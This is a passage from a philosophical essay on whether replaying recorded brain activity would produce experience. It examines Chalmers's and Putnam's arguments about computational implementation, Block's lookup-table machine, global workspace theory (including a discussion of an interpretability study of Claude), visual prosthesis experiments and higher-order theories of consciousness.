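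Putnam's rock lacks these connections even for the moves it makes. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition that appears on neither list. The rock also has nothing corresponding to the moves that a machine could make but doesn't make on a particular run. If the machine's rule includes a move from C to D, an implementation needs a physical state corresponding to C that would lead to one corresponding to D, even if the run consists of As and Bs and never reaches C. Chalmers says that Putnam has reproduced only a *trace* of the machine, the series of states from one run. In an example from Campero and colleagues, a device doesn't multiply just because something in it corresponds to 3 × 3 = 9 on one occasion. Other numbers would also have to lead to their own products.

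Chalmers therefore revises the definition. A system implements an automaton without inputs if there is a mapping from its physical states onto all the automaton's states such that:

for every transition P → Q in the automaton's rule, if the system is in a physical state that maps to P, this causes it to enter a physical state that maps to Q.

The condition covers every transition in the rule, whether or not it ever occurs, but it still isn't strict enough. Chalmers proves that any system, even a rock, implements every automaton without inputs if it contains a *clock* and a *dial*. A clock is a part that reliably runs through a long series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part that stays in whichever of its many positions someone puts it. The clock makes the actual sequence reliable, and its states with the dial in another position can stand for any states of the automaton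 that the run never reaches. Chalmers takes this to show that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since each state can lead to only one other.

Inputs allow a system's behaviour to branch. The rule now consists of transitions of the form (I, S) → (S′, O), where input I and state S together determine the next state S′ and output O. The clock and dial are no longer enough, because they would do the same thing whatever the input.

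A replayed brain also does the same thing whatever the input, because the recording guarantees that each state will follow the last. In this respect it is much like one of Chalmers's clocks. Chalmers remarks that a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system.

Chalmers argues that this standard can include people who are blind, deaf and completely paralysed if we draw the system's boundary further in and count stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as input. Such people rarely receive this stimulation, but their brains would respond to it. The replayed brain still doesn't meet the standard, because the clamps on its neurons would override stimulation at any point.

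### States with separate parts

Even if we include inputs, some simple systems still count as implementing complicated computations. Suppose a machine tests whether each number it receives is prime, then outputs zero either way. A much simpler machine outputs zero without testing anything. Chalmers shows that the simpler machine would implement the prime-tester if it also had a dial and kept a list of every number it received. Each possible list is a different physical state, so we can map it to whatever state the prime-tester would have reached after those numbers.

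The same construction works for any two systems with the same input-output behaviour. Putnam had already argued that functionalism would then amount to behaviourism, and Chalmers's result nearly confirms this. Under functionalism, two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike as long as each carried a dial and a video camera that recorded their inputs.

Chalmers's solution is to describe machines whose states have parts. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, each state is a list of substates [S¹, …, Sⁿ], rather like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. The rule gives the next value of each substate, which may depend on the other substates and on the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton if it meets three conditions:

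1. Its internal state divides into n parts, each in a distinct region of the system.
2. A mapping takes the states of each part to values of the corresponding substate, and does the same for inputs and outputs.
3. For every transition ([I¹, …, Iᵏ], [S¹, …, Sⁿ]) → ([S′¹, …, S′ⁿ], [O¹, …, Oˡ]) in the rule, if the system's inputs and parts map to the left-hand side, this causes it to enter a state and produce an output that map to the right-hand side.

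A system's parts must be able to vary separately, and every combination of their states and inputs, including those that never occur, must lead to the right next combination of states.

A list of past inputs no longer helps, even if every part has its own copy. If we changed one part and left the others alone, the automaton's rule would usually require some of the others to take different values at the next step. But those parts would only add the latest input to their lists, as they would have done without the change.

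To get round this, every part would have to record the previous states of all the parts. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. No practical system could work like this, and probably no physically possible one could. Chalmers still thinks such a system shouldn't count as an implementation, and suggests the definition may need a further clause, perhaps requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition. Brown argues that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs also have trivial implementations, much like the ones Chalmers wanted to exclude. This gives functionalists a reason to keep inputs in their descriptions of minds.

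### A toy workspace

We can apply the definition to a very small workspace. Its input I is a light that is either green or red. At each step the workspace W takes on the colour of the light, and three other parts, for report (R), memory (M) and planning (P), take on the colour that the workspace had before:

W′ = I

R′ = M′ = P′ = W

The report part names the colour, the memory part stores it for a later question, and the planning part chooses a lever. Four parts with two possible values each have 16 combinations, and each combination can occur with either of two lights, so the rule covers 32 transitions.

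Suppose every part is still at "red" from an earlier light, and a green light comes on for two steps. The workspace switches to "green" first, followed by report, memory and planning. This run uses two of the 32 transitions. A device records it, returns the parts to their starting values and forces them through the same sequence again. The comparison case is a lookup table that stores the right report, answer to the later question and lever for each colour, but has no workspace.

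| Light | Working system | Replay of the green run | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | The workspace turns green and sends green to report, memory and planning | The same parts turn green in the same order, because the device sets each one | Gives the responses listed for green |
| Red | The workspace stays red and sends red to report, memory and planning | All the parts turn green anyway | Gives the responses listed for red |

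The replay matches the working system only in the first row, and even there it matches the states but not their causes. In the working system, report turns green because the workspace did, whereas in the replay it would have turned green even if someone had held the workspace at red. Chalmers's definition requires the earlier state to cause the later one, so the replay doesn't implement even the two transitions it displays.

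Each part of a replayed system may still work normally when considered on its own. In Zuboff's story, a piece of the brain would respond differently if its cartridge sent different impulses, so in a sense every neuron does what it did before. But the cartridge attached to one piece doesn't change when another piece changes. The replay preserves how each part responds to its own inputs but removes the parts' dependence on one another. A workspace is defined by that dependence, so preserving each neuron's function doesn't preserve the workspace's function.

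The replay could match both rows of the table if someone added a second recording, made under red light, and a sensor to choose between the two. But if someone switched the workspace to red halfway through the green recording, report would still turn green. The improved replay is a lookup table whose entries are recordings of the whole system.

### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a lookup table that could hold a conversation. He used it to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone says. His machine takes an hour-long Turing test, in which it exchanges typed messages with a judge.

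People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team listing every one in which the second speaker's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, A, a machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way for the whole hour.

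The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. The list would be extremely long, as even a table for the toy workspace would need more than a million entries to cover every sequence of 20 lights. But Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle, and he argues that the same method could produce a robot that matched human behaviour in every situation, if its senses had finite resolution.

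Block considers the objection that he is just giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He replies with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but once we know his method we no longer take this as evidence that he is clever. Our ordinary concept of intelligence therefore already allows for misleading performances. Block admits that he can't say exactly what kind of internal processing intelligence requires, but he thinks a clear case of a system that lacks it is enough to refute the behaviourist view.

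Block's argument is about intelligence, but functionalists can apply it to experience too, since they think internal organization matters. A functionalist who rejects the lookup table needn't also reject replay, because the two have different defects. Block's machine would respond correctly even to remarks that the judge never makes, but nothing inside it plays the role of belief, memory or reasoning. A replayed brain goes through all the internal states of the original, but it can't respond correctly to anything that wasn't in the recording.

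Under Chalmers's definitions, a large enough lookup table arguably implements every automaton with the right inputs and outputs, as long as the automaton's states have no parts, because the machine's place in the table records everything that has happened so far. Chalmers finds it troubling that such a table might be as conscious as a person, and this is one of his reasons for requiring states with separate parts.

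### Whether computation depends on an observer

Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that everything implements every program. His deeper objection was that nothing in physics makes one state a 0 and another a 1. He argued that people define carburettors by their physical effects but computers by symbols that an observer assigns. If he is right, there is no fact about whether the brain is running a program, and so none about whether a replayed brain is still running it.

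Campero and colleagues describe an electronic gate that illustrates the problem. Its output is 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If we call 5 volts "1" and 0 volts "0", the gate computes AND. If we swap the labels, the same gate computes OR.

The way in which the output depends on the inputs is the same under both labellings. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, rely on facts of this kind to answer Searle. They agree that labels depend on observers, and also that a single series of physical states is open to many interpretations. One example they discuss is a changing voltage that someone could read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as a list of share prices. But an observer can't choose how a system would respond if someone changed its inputs or interfered with its parts. On their view, consciousness can depend on a computation only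 if two conditions hold:

- The computation belongs to the system whatever anyone calls its states, just as a triangle keeps its angles when we rename the axes of a graph.
- The system's variables constrain one another, in ways that show up when someone intervenes on them.

They consider both conditions necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. The answer won't satisfy those who think computing requires a user to encode the inputs and decode the outputs, and Ma and Kanai accept that this dispute remains open. A bare functionalist can avoid the dispute by talking about causal roles instead of computations. On either approach, a replay is like the changing voltage, because it has only one fixed series of states and its parts don't depend on one another.

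### Complete roles, inside and out

The same two researchers turn these conditions into mathematical definitions in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They start with a system's behaviour at its boundary, and define the role of a state x as

bₓ(w) = o(δ*(x, w)) for every possible input sequence w.

Here δ*(x, w) is the state that the system would reach from x after receiving w, and o gives its output in that state. Two states are functionally the same if they would lead to the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's labels, but it doesn't distinguish a system from a complete lookup table that copies its behaviour.

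They therefore add what happens inside:

ρ(x)(a, ω, J) = the values of J over time, starting from x, under intervention a and inputs ω.

The intervention a might hold one part fixed, stimulate it or disconnect it. The readout J might be the system's output, the state of an internal part, or several of these together. Two states now have the same role only if they give the same result for every combination of intervention, inputs and readout. The interventions and readouts must correspond to real divisions in the system, so nobody can pass the test by inventing a clever code. In the toy workspace, holding W at red under a green light turns report, memory and planning red, whereas the lookup table has no counterpart of W to hold.

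Kanai and Ma's own example has two variables, x and y, and an input u, each of which is 0 or 1:

x′ = y

y′ = x ⊕ u

The output is the current value of x. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. Both variables start at 0. If the first input is 1 and the rest are 0, the first five outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. If the inputs are all 0, so are the outputs. The outputs are also all 0 if only the first input is 1 but someone resets y to 0 immediately after the first step. An implementation must produce the correct outputs in all three cases.

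| Candidate system | Right outputs for all input sequences | Right responses to internal interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent machine that stores x and y and keeps updating them | Yes | Yes |
| Unfolded circuit with new copies of x and y for each step | Yes, up to a fixed length | No |
| Boundary table listing the output for every input sequence | Yes | No |
| Trace player that repeats the outputs of one run | No | No |

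The trace player for the run above would produce 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 even if every input were 0, so its input-output behavior is enough to show that it doesn't perform the function. It is only an approximate model of a replayed brain, which reproduces internal states as well as outputs. But those states make the replayed brain no more sensitive to its inputs than the trace player is.

The verdict on the unfolded circuit is more controversial. The recurrent machine has one lasting component for y, which someone can hold at 0 for as long as they like. To do the same in the unfolded circuit, they would have to hold every copy of y at 0. Kanai and Ma infer that the unfolding argument shows only that the two systems behave alike, and they leave open whether the lasting component matters to consciousness. Doerig and colleagues would presumably ask what evidence could show that it matters when the two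 systems would make identical reports.

Real brains are noisy, so requiring an exact match would be too strict, and Kanai and Ma also allow approximate ones. It's hard to say how close a match must be, but replay isn't a borderline case, because a replayed brain doesn't respond to a red light at all.

### The consequence for replay

Suppose a functionalist theory implies experience in every system that performs some function F. If performing F requires that a system would respond correctly if its inputs or states were different, a replayed brain doesn't perform F, and the theory doesn't imply that the brain has any experience. To rule out experience in the replayed brain, a functionalist must also hold that F is necessary for experience. Anyone who thinks that having the experience is the same as performing F holds this.

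This reasoning also applies beyond computational functionalism, since Lewis's definition of pain relies on tendencies too. In a fully replayed brain, no pattern of firing tends to produce any other, because the recording determines the next pattern regardless of the present one.

The implication does hold for a theory based only on actual activity. If an experience depends only on which neurons fire and when, an exact replay must include the experience. A scattered replay must include it too, unless the theory adds a condition about distance. The working hypothesis of Gidon and colleagues has this consequence if we read it as a claim about firing alone.

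A critic of functionalism can also attack the requirement that a system be able to respond to inputs it doesn't receive. Tim Maudlin objected in 1989 that machinery idle during an experience can't make a difference to it, and Kanai and Ma reply that the parts that matter are active during the run itself. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, also rejects Chalmers's appeal to what a system would have done. But functionalists who gave up the requirement would need another way to avoid concluding that Putnam's rock has a mind. They could require that a system's parts actually cause one another's states as the computation runs, but a replayed brain fails that condition too.

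## Global workspace theory applied to replayed brain activity

According to global workspace theory, a content becomes conscious through a series of events in the brain, and replay disrupts some of these events more than others. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) build on Baars's picture of separate specialized processes. They add that conscious access evolved to connect these processes, to make the abilities of each available to the others and to combine them for unfamiliar tasks.

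### From entry to use

Contents compete for a place in the workspace, and only those that enter it can become conscious. While one content occupies the workspace, the others are kept out, though they are sometimes held in temporary stores and may enter later. This is why people attending to something else can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

Ignition occurs about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus. Activity keeps spreading because the neurons excite one another. A stimulus below the threshold sets off only a limited wave of activity in specialized circuits, which soon dies away. When experimenters present the same stimulus many times at exactly the threshold, the brain tends to ignite either fully or not at all each time.

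Dehaene's example in the joint paper by Mudrik and colleagues is an experiment with a dot so faint that macaques saw it only some of the time. Areas of visual cortex responded strongly whether or not a monkey reported the dot. Neurons in prefrontal cortex ignited when the monkey reported it, even when there was no dot.

The ignited state then sustains itself without further input from the stimulus, so a very brief flash can stay in mind. The pattern of active and silent workspace neurons encodes the content. The workspace broadcasts this pattern to other processes, which can then use the content, for instance to name an object or decide what to do about it.

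### What replay preserves

At all three steps of the replay experiment, the firing from the original competition recurs, including the firing for contents that lost. But the contents don't compete during the replay, because the device has already fixed what every neuron will do. For example, a gorilla walking past during the replay couldn't displace the green light.

The replay imitates ignition in the same way. Activity rises steeply at the right moment, but it doesn't amplify itself, because the clamps produce the rise. Gidon and colleagues include self-sustained activity among the things a device could replay exactly. A device can replay the activity, but the replayed activity is not self-sustained, because the device sustains it.

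The claim that ignition is all-or-none means that a slightly weaker stimulus would have produced a much smaller response. Researchers establish this by comparing many trials, because a single recording shows a steep rise but not how the brain would have responded to a weaker stimulus.

Broadcast survives better, at least at first. In step 1, the synapses still work, so spikes travel along the axons, transmitter crosses the synapses and current enters the receiving neurons. The clamps then cancel the current's effect on those neurons' voltage. In step 2, the transmitter still binds to its receptors, but light keeps the channels closed, so no current enters. In step 3, no axons carry signals from the removed visual cortex to the rest of the brain. Delivery of the content therefore becomes less complete at each step, although the firing never changes.

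Replay only imitates the use of the content. Neurons involved in memory and planning fire as they did when they used it, and the participant presses the button, but none of this depends on what the workspace neurons do. The same is true of the toy workspace under replay.

### Signature, arrival and availability

Whether replayed brain activity is enough for experience depends on what global workspace theory takes experience to be. "Broadcast" can mean a pattern of firing, the delivery of a content, or what that delivery makes possible, and each meaning gives a different reading of the theory.

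On what we can call the *signature reading*, an experience occurs whenever the brain shows the neural signature of conscious access, which is ignition with its usual timing and spread. This reading favours experience under replay, because measurements of the replayed brain would show the same late, steep and widespread rise in activity. It also favours experience in scattered replay, unless the signature includes the location of the neurons. A supporter could avoid both results by requiring ignition to be self-amplifying, but the theory would then be about how neurons affect one another, not just about a pattern of activity.

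On the *arrival reading*, an experience occurs when a content reaches many receiving processes. It is unclear whether this happens in step 1, because current enters a clamped neuron but doesn't affect its firing. If the current's arrival is enough, the theory allows experience in step 1 but not in step 2. If the content must also have some effect on the receiving processes, the theory already rules out experience in step 1.

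The answer also depends on how the replay device works. Gidon and colleagues (2025) simulated a network of five cortical neurons driven by two input nodes. Green light switched on both nodes, while red light switched on only one. They compared two devices for replaying the network's response to green. An overriding device overwrites a neuron's voltage regardless of the signals the neuron receives. A correcting device measures the voltage and adds only the current needed to bring it to the recorded value. When they showed the network a red light during the green replay, the correcting device supplied the input missing from the second node and injected nothing into the neuron whose input had arrived normally.

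With a correcting device, one neuron can still make another fire. If a whole brain started in the same state as before and random noise didn't make its activity diverge, the device might have to supply little more than the missing signals from the eyes. The content would arrive at the receiving processes in the ordinary way, so the arrival reading would imply experience. If the synapses were blocked, the content would no longer arrive that way, because the device would have to produce all the firing itself.

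This makes step 1 of the original thought experiment ambiguous. Gidon and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the clamps override every input, but treated the voltage clamp as a correcting device in the later simulation. Someone who accepts experience in step 1 and rejects it in step 2 may be imagining a clamp that corrects.

On the *availability reading*, an experience occurs when a content is in the workspace and many processes can use it for whatever they are doing. On this reading, there is no experience under replay with either device. Suppose that halfway through the replay someone asks the participant which fruit is the same colour as the light. Her language and memory systems can't use "green" to find an answer, because the device keeps their activity identical to the recording. For the same reason, no other content could reach them through the workspace.

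### Which reading the theory's proponents hold

Experiments on ordinary brains can't easily decide between these readings, since ignition, arrival and availability normally occur together. Restricting the theory to humans doesn't help either, because although the brain in step 1 is human, the evidence for the theory comes from human brains in which nobody has separated the three.

Proponents' writings favour availability, though not uniformly. In the joint paper, Dehaene writes that "Global availability is the key difference between conscious and unconscious processes", and a figure caption in his section equates what we experience as consciousness with the availability of information. This quotation follows his remark that the special thing about conscious information is a non-linear ignition that leads to global availability, which on its own might suggest that ignition is what matters.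 His summary of the theory lists ignition and broadcasting as its key neural feature, and the flexible sharing of information as its key computational feature.

Dehaene and Naccache's commentary is more revealing because it applies the theory to a system without neurons. They discuss a study of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in which Gurnee and colleagues at the company report a workspace-like set of internal representations called the J-space. The researchers found it by measuring how strongly each internal activation influences the words Claude eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. Dehaene and Naccache call this averaging the conceptual heart of the method. It distinguishes contents that Claude is ready to report from contents that merely affect its output on one occasion. A content can belong to the J-space even if Claude never mentions it, as long as Claude could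 mention it.

The commentary also puts a lot of weight on an experiment in which researchers replaced the representation of Spanish in Claude's J-space with that of French while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered "French". Asked for the country's old currency, it gave the franc instead of the peseta. It kept writing in Spanish, however, which the commentary treats as a routine skill that doesn't need the workspace. In a replayed brain, by contrast, replacing green with red in the workspace neurons would leave the participant's reports, memories and plans unchanged.

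In the first draft of the commentary, Dehaene and Naccache thought that nobody had fully demonstrated ignition in Claude, but they still considered the J-space globally available. Later analyses found some all-or-none transitions. Dehaene and Naccache describe ignition as a signature of conscious access, but they call global broadcasting "definitional". They explain that broadcasting makes a content available to all receiving processors "so that any processor can read it and act on it", and a clamped memory system can't act on anything it reads. They also think that dedicated types of neuron are "largely irrelevant" to whether a machine could have conscious processing. These views make it hard to attribute the signature reading to them.

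Dehaene and Naccache's remarks on sustained activity could give some support to the view that replayed brain activity is conscious. Claude mostly lacks the loops that keep a content active in the human workspace. They consider this an important difference, but suggest that Claude's successive layers might play a similar role. So they may not require a workspace to sustain its contents exactly as a brain does, and they might not treat a replay's reliance on an outside device to keep neurons firing as decisive. The replayed contents would still not be globally available, however.

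Patrick Butlin and colleagues have proposed a list of indicators of consciousness in AI systems, some of which are based on global workspace theory. An indicator is evidence of consciousness, not a definition of it, so even a replayed brain that had several of them wouldn't show that workspace theory implies experience under replay.

### What follows for full replay

One of Dehaene's conditions seems to contradict Gidon and colleagues' claim that nothing in workspace theory rules out experience in a disconnected brain. He says that information necessarily stays unconscious when the neurons encoding it are functionally disconnected from the workspace neurons, as some in the brainstem are. In step 2, light disconnects all the brain's neurons from one another, including those in visual cortex that encode green. An overriding clamp has much the same effect in step 1.

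On the signature reading, a content is in the workspace whenever the right neurons fire in the right pattern. Green therefore doesn't need to reach the workspace during a replay, because the workspace neurons are already firing in the pattern that encodes it. On the availability reading, other processes must also be able to use that pattern.

Under global workspace theory, a content is not conscious merely because it could become usable. Dehaene classifies a content waiting in a temporary store as preconscious, even though it might enter the workspace a moment later. A critic might also argue that green remains available in step 1 because the participant could use it as soon as someone switched off the clamps, but the theory requires a stricter kind of availability.

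Dehaene and Naccache write that, in humans and other animals, being conscious of some information is "nothing more, nothing less" than its entry into the workspace. That makes entry both necessary and sufficient for being conscious of the information. Combined with the availability reading, workspace theory then implies that a fully replayed brain has *no* experience, which is considerably stronger than not implying that it has any.

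Someone could accept Dehaene and Naccache's account of conscious access and still think that experience is something further. The account would then permit experience under replay, because it covers only when a content is accessible, not whether there is something it is like to have it. Dehaene and Naccache reject this option because they expect the apparent further question to disappear once researchers understand how brains process conscious information. However, none of these passages was written about replay, and a proponent who had considered it might word them differently.

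### Driving only part of the brain

The theory's implications are less definite when a device controls only some neurons and the rest respond freely. The table compares five cases, each using a recording of the participant seeing green.

| What the device controls | Signature reading | Arrival reading | Availability reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron, with an overriding device | Experience | Depends on what counts as arriving | No experience |
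| Every neuron, with a correcting device | Experience | Experience, while the synapses work | No experience |
| Visual cortex only | Experience if the workspace ignites | Experience if the content is broadcast | Experience if the content enters the workspace |
| Workspace neurons only | Experience | Experience | Probably experience |
| Receiving processes only | Experience if the workspace ignites | Depends on what counts as arriving | No experience |

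When the device controls only the visual cortex, the rest of the brain gets the same signals as it did when the participant saw the real light. If nothing else occupies the workspace, green can enter it, and the participant can name the color, remember it and answer questions about it. All three readings imply that she sees green.

Dehaene says that information becomes conscious only when its representation receives amplification from higher areas, and a clamped visual cortex can't respond to amplification. But the recording already contains the amplified firing, so the workspace receives its normal input. If the theory required the amplification itself, the participant would fail to see green while still reporting it sincerely and correctly. That would be awkward for a theory whose proponents rely on reports to find out what people experience.

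When the device controls only the workspace neurons, green enters without competing, and nothing can displace it while the device is on. But the device doesn't control the receiving processes, so they can use green for any task that doesn't require a new content. Dehaene allows ignition to start inside the brain without a stimulus, as when someone recalls a memory. This suggests that the content doesn't need a particular origin, but he doesn't say whether it has to win a competition for entry.

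When the device controls only the receiving processes, the workspace can still select green, ignite and send it out, but no other process can use it. On the availability reading, there is no experience in this case, even though the device leaves the workspace alone. It is unclear how many receivers must be free of the device's control for experience to occur. Losing speech alone shouldn't matter, as report is only one use of a conscious content. If the device also took over memory, then planning, then everything else, the number of processes able to use the content would fall gradually, whereas ignition is supposed to be all-or-none. Proponents haven't said at what point the content would stop being conscious.

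### Electrical stimulation of visual cortex

Visual prostheses are a crude version of the case in which a device drives part of the visual cortex. They send current through implanted electrodes, which makes people see spots of light called phosphenes. Researchers hoped phosphenes would combine into shapes like pixels on a screen, but participants had trouble seeing shapes in them. In *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*, Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020) instead traced letters on the surface of the cortex by activating electrodes in sequence. According to Lab Manager, a trade magazine, they tested four sighted people who already had electrodes implanted for epilepsy monitoring and two blind people in a prosthesis study. Static stimulation didn't produce letters, but both sighted and blind participants recognized the traced ones.

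Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021), in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, used electrodes that penetrate the cortex. According to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, the participant was a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. She saw phosphenes from 88 of the 96 electrodes and could distinguish the effects of electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart. After training, she recognized letters such as I, L and O.

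These results show that a visual experience doesn't need a signal from the eye. The devices control too little of the brain to show that it can also occur without interaction between neurons. Technology Networks' *blind adults were able to see letters traced on their brain* quotes Beauchamp, who estimates that the primary visual cortex contains half a billion neurons and says that his team stimulated a small fraction of them with a few electrodes. The other neurons and the rest of the brain could still respond.

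Driven and free activity can also contribute to the same experience. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes a patient with electrodes over a region that responds to faces. During stimulation, he saw illusory faces on top of whatever object he was looking at. On a workspace account, the artificial activity and the normal activity produced by the object both contributed to the content that entered the workspace.

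Stimulating a visual area doesn't always lead to a report. According to *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, most sites where larger currents produce reportable percepts in humans lie around the primary visual cortex and a face-selective area. Macaques seem to need special training to detect stimulation in visual areas beyond the primary one. A workspace theorist would expect something like this if firing in those areas often fails to reach the workspace. Alternatively, the firing the electrodes produce may be too unnatural to represent anything.

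Newer implants record from the brain as well as stimulating it. Science Media Centre Spain's *Electrodes capable of evoking vision and adapting in real time are implanted* (2025) reports on two blind people with such an implant, who recognized movements, shapes and some letters. In Neuroscience News' *AI-Driven Brain Implant Brings “Two-Way” Artificial Vision Closer to Reality*, one of the researchers says they can predict from the recorded activity whether a person will see anything and roughly how bright it will be. What people see therefore depends on how their neurons respond to the current. This fits both the view that interaction matters and the view that only firing matters, since the recordings measure which neurons the current caused to fire.

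### Whether driving more neurons could reduce experience

Gidon and colleagues predict that if experience depends on neurons affecting one another, adding electrodes to a visual prosthesis would improve it at first but reduce the visual experience beyond some limit. More electrodes can convey more detail, but as the device determines the activity of a larger area, the neurons there have less influence on one another.

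On the availability reading of workspace theory, a device could control every neuron in the visual cortex without affecting the experience, as long as it sent the right signals to a workspace and receivers that were free to respond. Controlling far fewer neurons could end the experience if those neurons let memory, speech and planning use the content. A limit on how many visual neurons a device could control follows more directly from integrated information theory, or from recurrent processing theory if feedback matters for its own sake.

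No existing prosthesis comes close to testing it. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes arrays with 1,024 channels in monkeys, and these devices add current to neurons without overriding their other inputs. Beauchamp and colleagues' static patterns failed to convey shapes, but people still see spots of light under this kind of stimulation, so the failure doesn't show that stimulating more electrodes at once produces less experience.

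Even a perfect device might not settle the question. Suppose it replayed the recording of green in every neuron of the visual cortex and left the rest of the brain free. The rest of the brain would receive exactly the same signals as it did when she saw the real light, so the participant would say that she saw green whether or not her experience had faded. If the device sent different signals, her report might change, but perhaps only because her visual cortex could no longer process edges and colours. People who think that experience depends on firing alone would also expect her to see less in that case.

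## Higher-order theories applied to replayed brain activity

In an ordinary brain, a sensation of green usually helps cause the higher-order state that represents it. An overriding replay device breaks this causal link, because it produces the firing in visual cortex and prefrontal cortex separately. Some higher-order theorists can easily accept the broken link. For them, the harder question is whether the replayed firing still represents anything.

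### Four versions of the theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* calls theories "actualist" if they hold that a state is conscious only when the person actually has a thought about it at the time. Rosenthal's theory is the main example. The thought is separate from the sensation, and in it the person must assert that she is in the state, rather than wonder or doubt whether she is. Rosenthal (2018) argues in *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance* that the higher-order state is a thought, since people who can talk can report their conscious states, and someone who reports a pain is expressing the thought that she is in pain.

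On this version, the higher-order thought alone determines what the experience is like. If someone has a sensation of red and a higher-order thought that she is sensing green, she experiences green. The sensation can affect what her experience is like only by helping to cause the thought. It also has many other effects, such as on how quickly she responds to the next thing she sees.

Brown, Lau and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux have developed a view on which the higher-order representation *is* the experience. On this view, there is never anything it is like to be in the first-order state, even in ordinary perception. Mudrik and colleagues call the view's higher-order states "full-content" because they must represent everything the person experiences.

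Lau's own theory, perceptual reality monitoring, is about telling reliable sensory signals from noise. It needs much simpler higher-order states, which only point to a sensory state and mark it as reliable. *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?* (Lau and Brown 2019) describes a closely related view on which the two states jointly determine the experience. The content of the higher-order state is something like "I am vividly perceiving the content of F", where F is the sensory state that supplies the color.

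The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed a dispositional version, in which a sensation is conscious if it is held in a short-term store from which it could directly cause a higher-order thought, even if it never does. This avoids supposing that a person looking at a crowded street has a separate thought about every detail she consciously sees.

### Higher-order states with nothing to represent

If the sensation and the thought are separate, the thought could presumably occur without the sensation. Philosophers call such a thought an *empty* higher-order state. On Rosenthal's version of the theory, someone who has the right thought but no sensation of green would have exactly the same experience as someone who senses green.

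Ned Block argued in 2011 that this makes the theory incoherent. He was criticizing what he called ambitious higher-order theories, which claim to explain what it is like to have an experience as well as how people become aware of their own mental states. In Lau and Brown's version of the argument, the person with the empty state has a conscious experience, so one of her states should be conscious. Under the theory, a state is conscious only if she is aware of being in it. The sensation can't be the conscious state because it doesn't exist, and the higher-order thought can't be because she has no further thought about it.

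Rosenthal replied that the non-existent sensation is the conscious state. This is less strange than it sounds, since people often describe things that don't exist. For example, someone might be annoyed by a rude letter they think a friend wrote, even though the friend never wrote one. Calling the missing sensation conscious only means that the higher-order thought describes the person as having it. Lau and Brown report that some readers find this perfectly sensible and others find it unacceptable.

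Weisberg (2011), by contrast, accepted Block's charge that he was "abusing the notion of what-it's-like-ness". He argued that higher-order theories explain the sense of "what it is like" that a theory of consciousness needs, and that the incoherence arises only if one accepts Block's own controversial notion of experience. If the phrase just means how a person's mental life appears to her, an empty thought can determine that without a sensation.

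Others reject the assumption that caused the problem. Berger argues in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States* that consciousness belongs to the person, so the empty case doesn't need a conscious state. Brown holds that the empty case does have a conscious state, which is the higher-order thought. *phenomenally hot*, a blog post defending Brown's view, distinguishes being the target of a higher-order thought from there being something it is like to be in a state. According to the post, nothing is the target of a higher-order thought in the empty case, but there is something it is like to have the thought. Block objected that the thought would then have to be about itself, but the post denies this.

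Any of these replies would remove the contradiction, but the theory's defenders would still be committed to the surprising claim that a person can experience having a sensation without having one. They have looked for evidence that this happens. Rosenthal gives the example of dental patients who experience drilling as painful even though an anaesthetic or a missing nerve makes pain impossible. Once they learn that they are probably feeling vibration and fear, they stop experiencing the drilling as painful, but they still remember the earlier sensation as pain.

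Lau and Brown discuss a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome in which people with damage to primary visual cortex have vivid hallucinations. They also describe experiments in which Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues showed volunteers striped patterns, making the patterns fainter where the volunteers were attending so that they could detect them equally well in attended and unattended places. The volunteers still said more often that they saw a pattern in the unattended places, including when there was none. In a similar experiment, volunteers judged which way the stripes tilted. They rated the unattended stripes as more visible, although they judged the tilt no more accurately.

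None of these cases is conclusive. The hallucinating patients still had other visual areas, which might have supplied the missing sensations, and Lau and Brown themselves prefer to locate first-order representations in those areas rather than in feedback to primary visual cortex. Inattention may also have changed what the volunteers were willing to report rather than what they saw, although the bias persisted when the experimenters told them after each trial whether they were right.

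### Why the missing link need not matter

A theorist who accepts empty higher-order states accepts that a higher-order thought can produce an experience of green even when no sensation of green caused the thought. The loss of that causal link under replay therefore gives her no reason to deny the experience. Replay should be easier for her to accept than the empty case, because the device also reproduces the firing in visual cortex. If that firing is still a sensation of green, the higher-order thought is true, even though the sensation didn't cause it.

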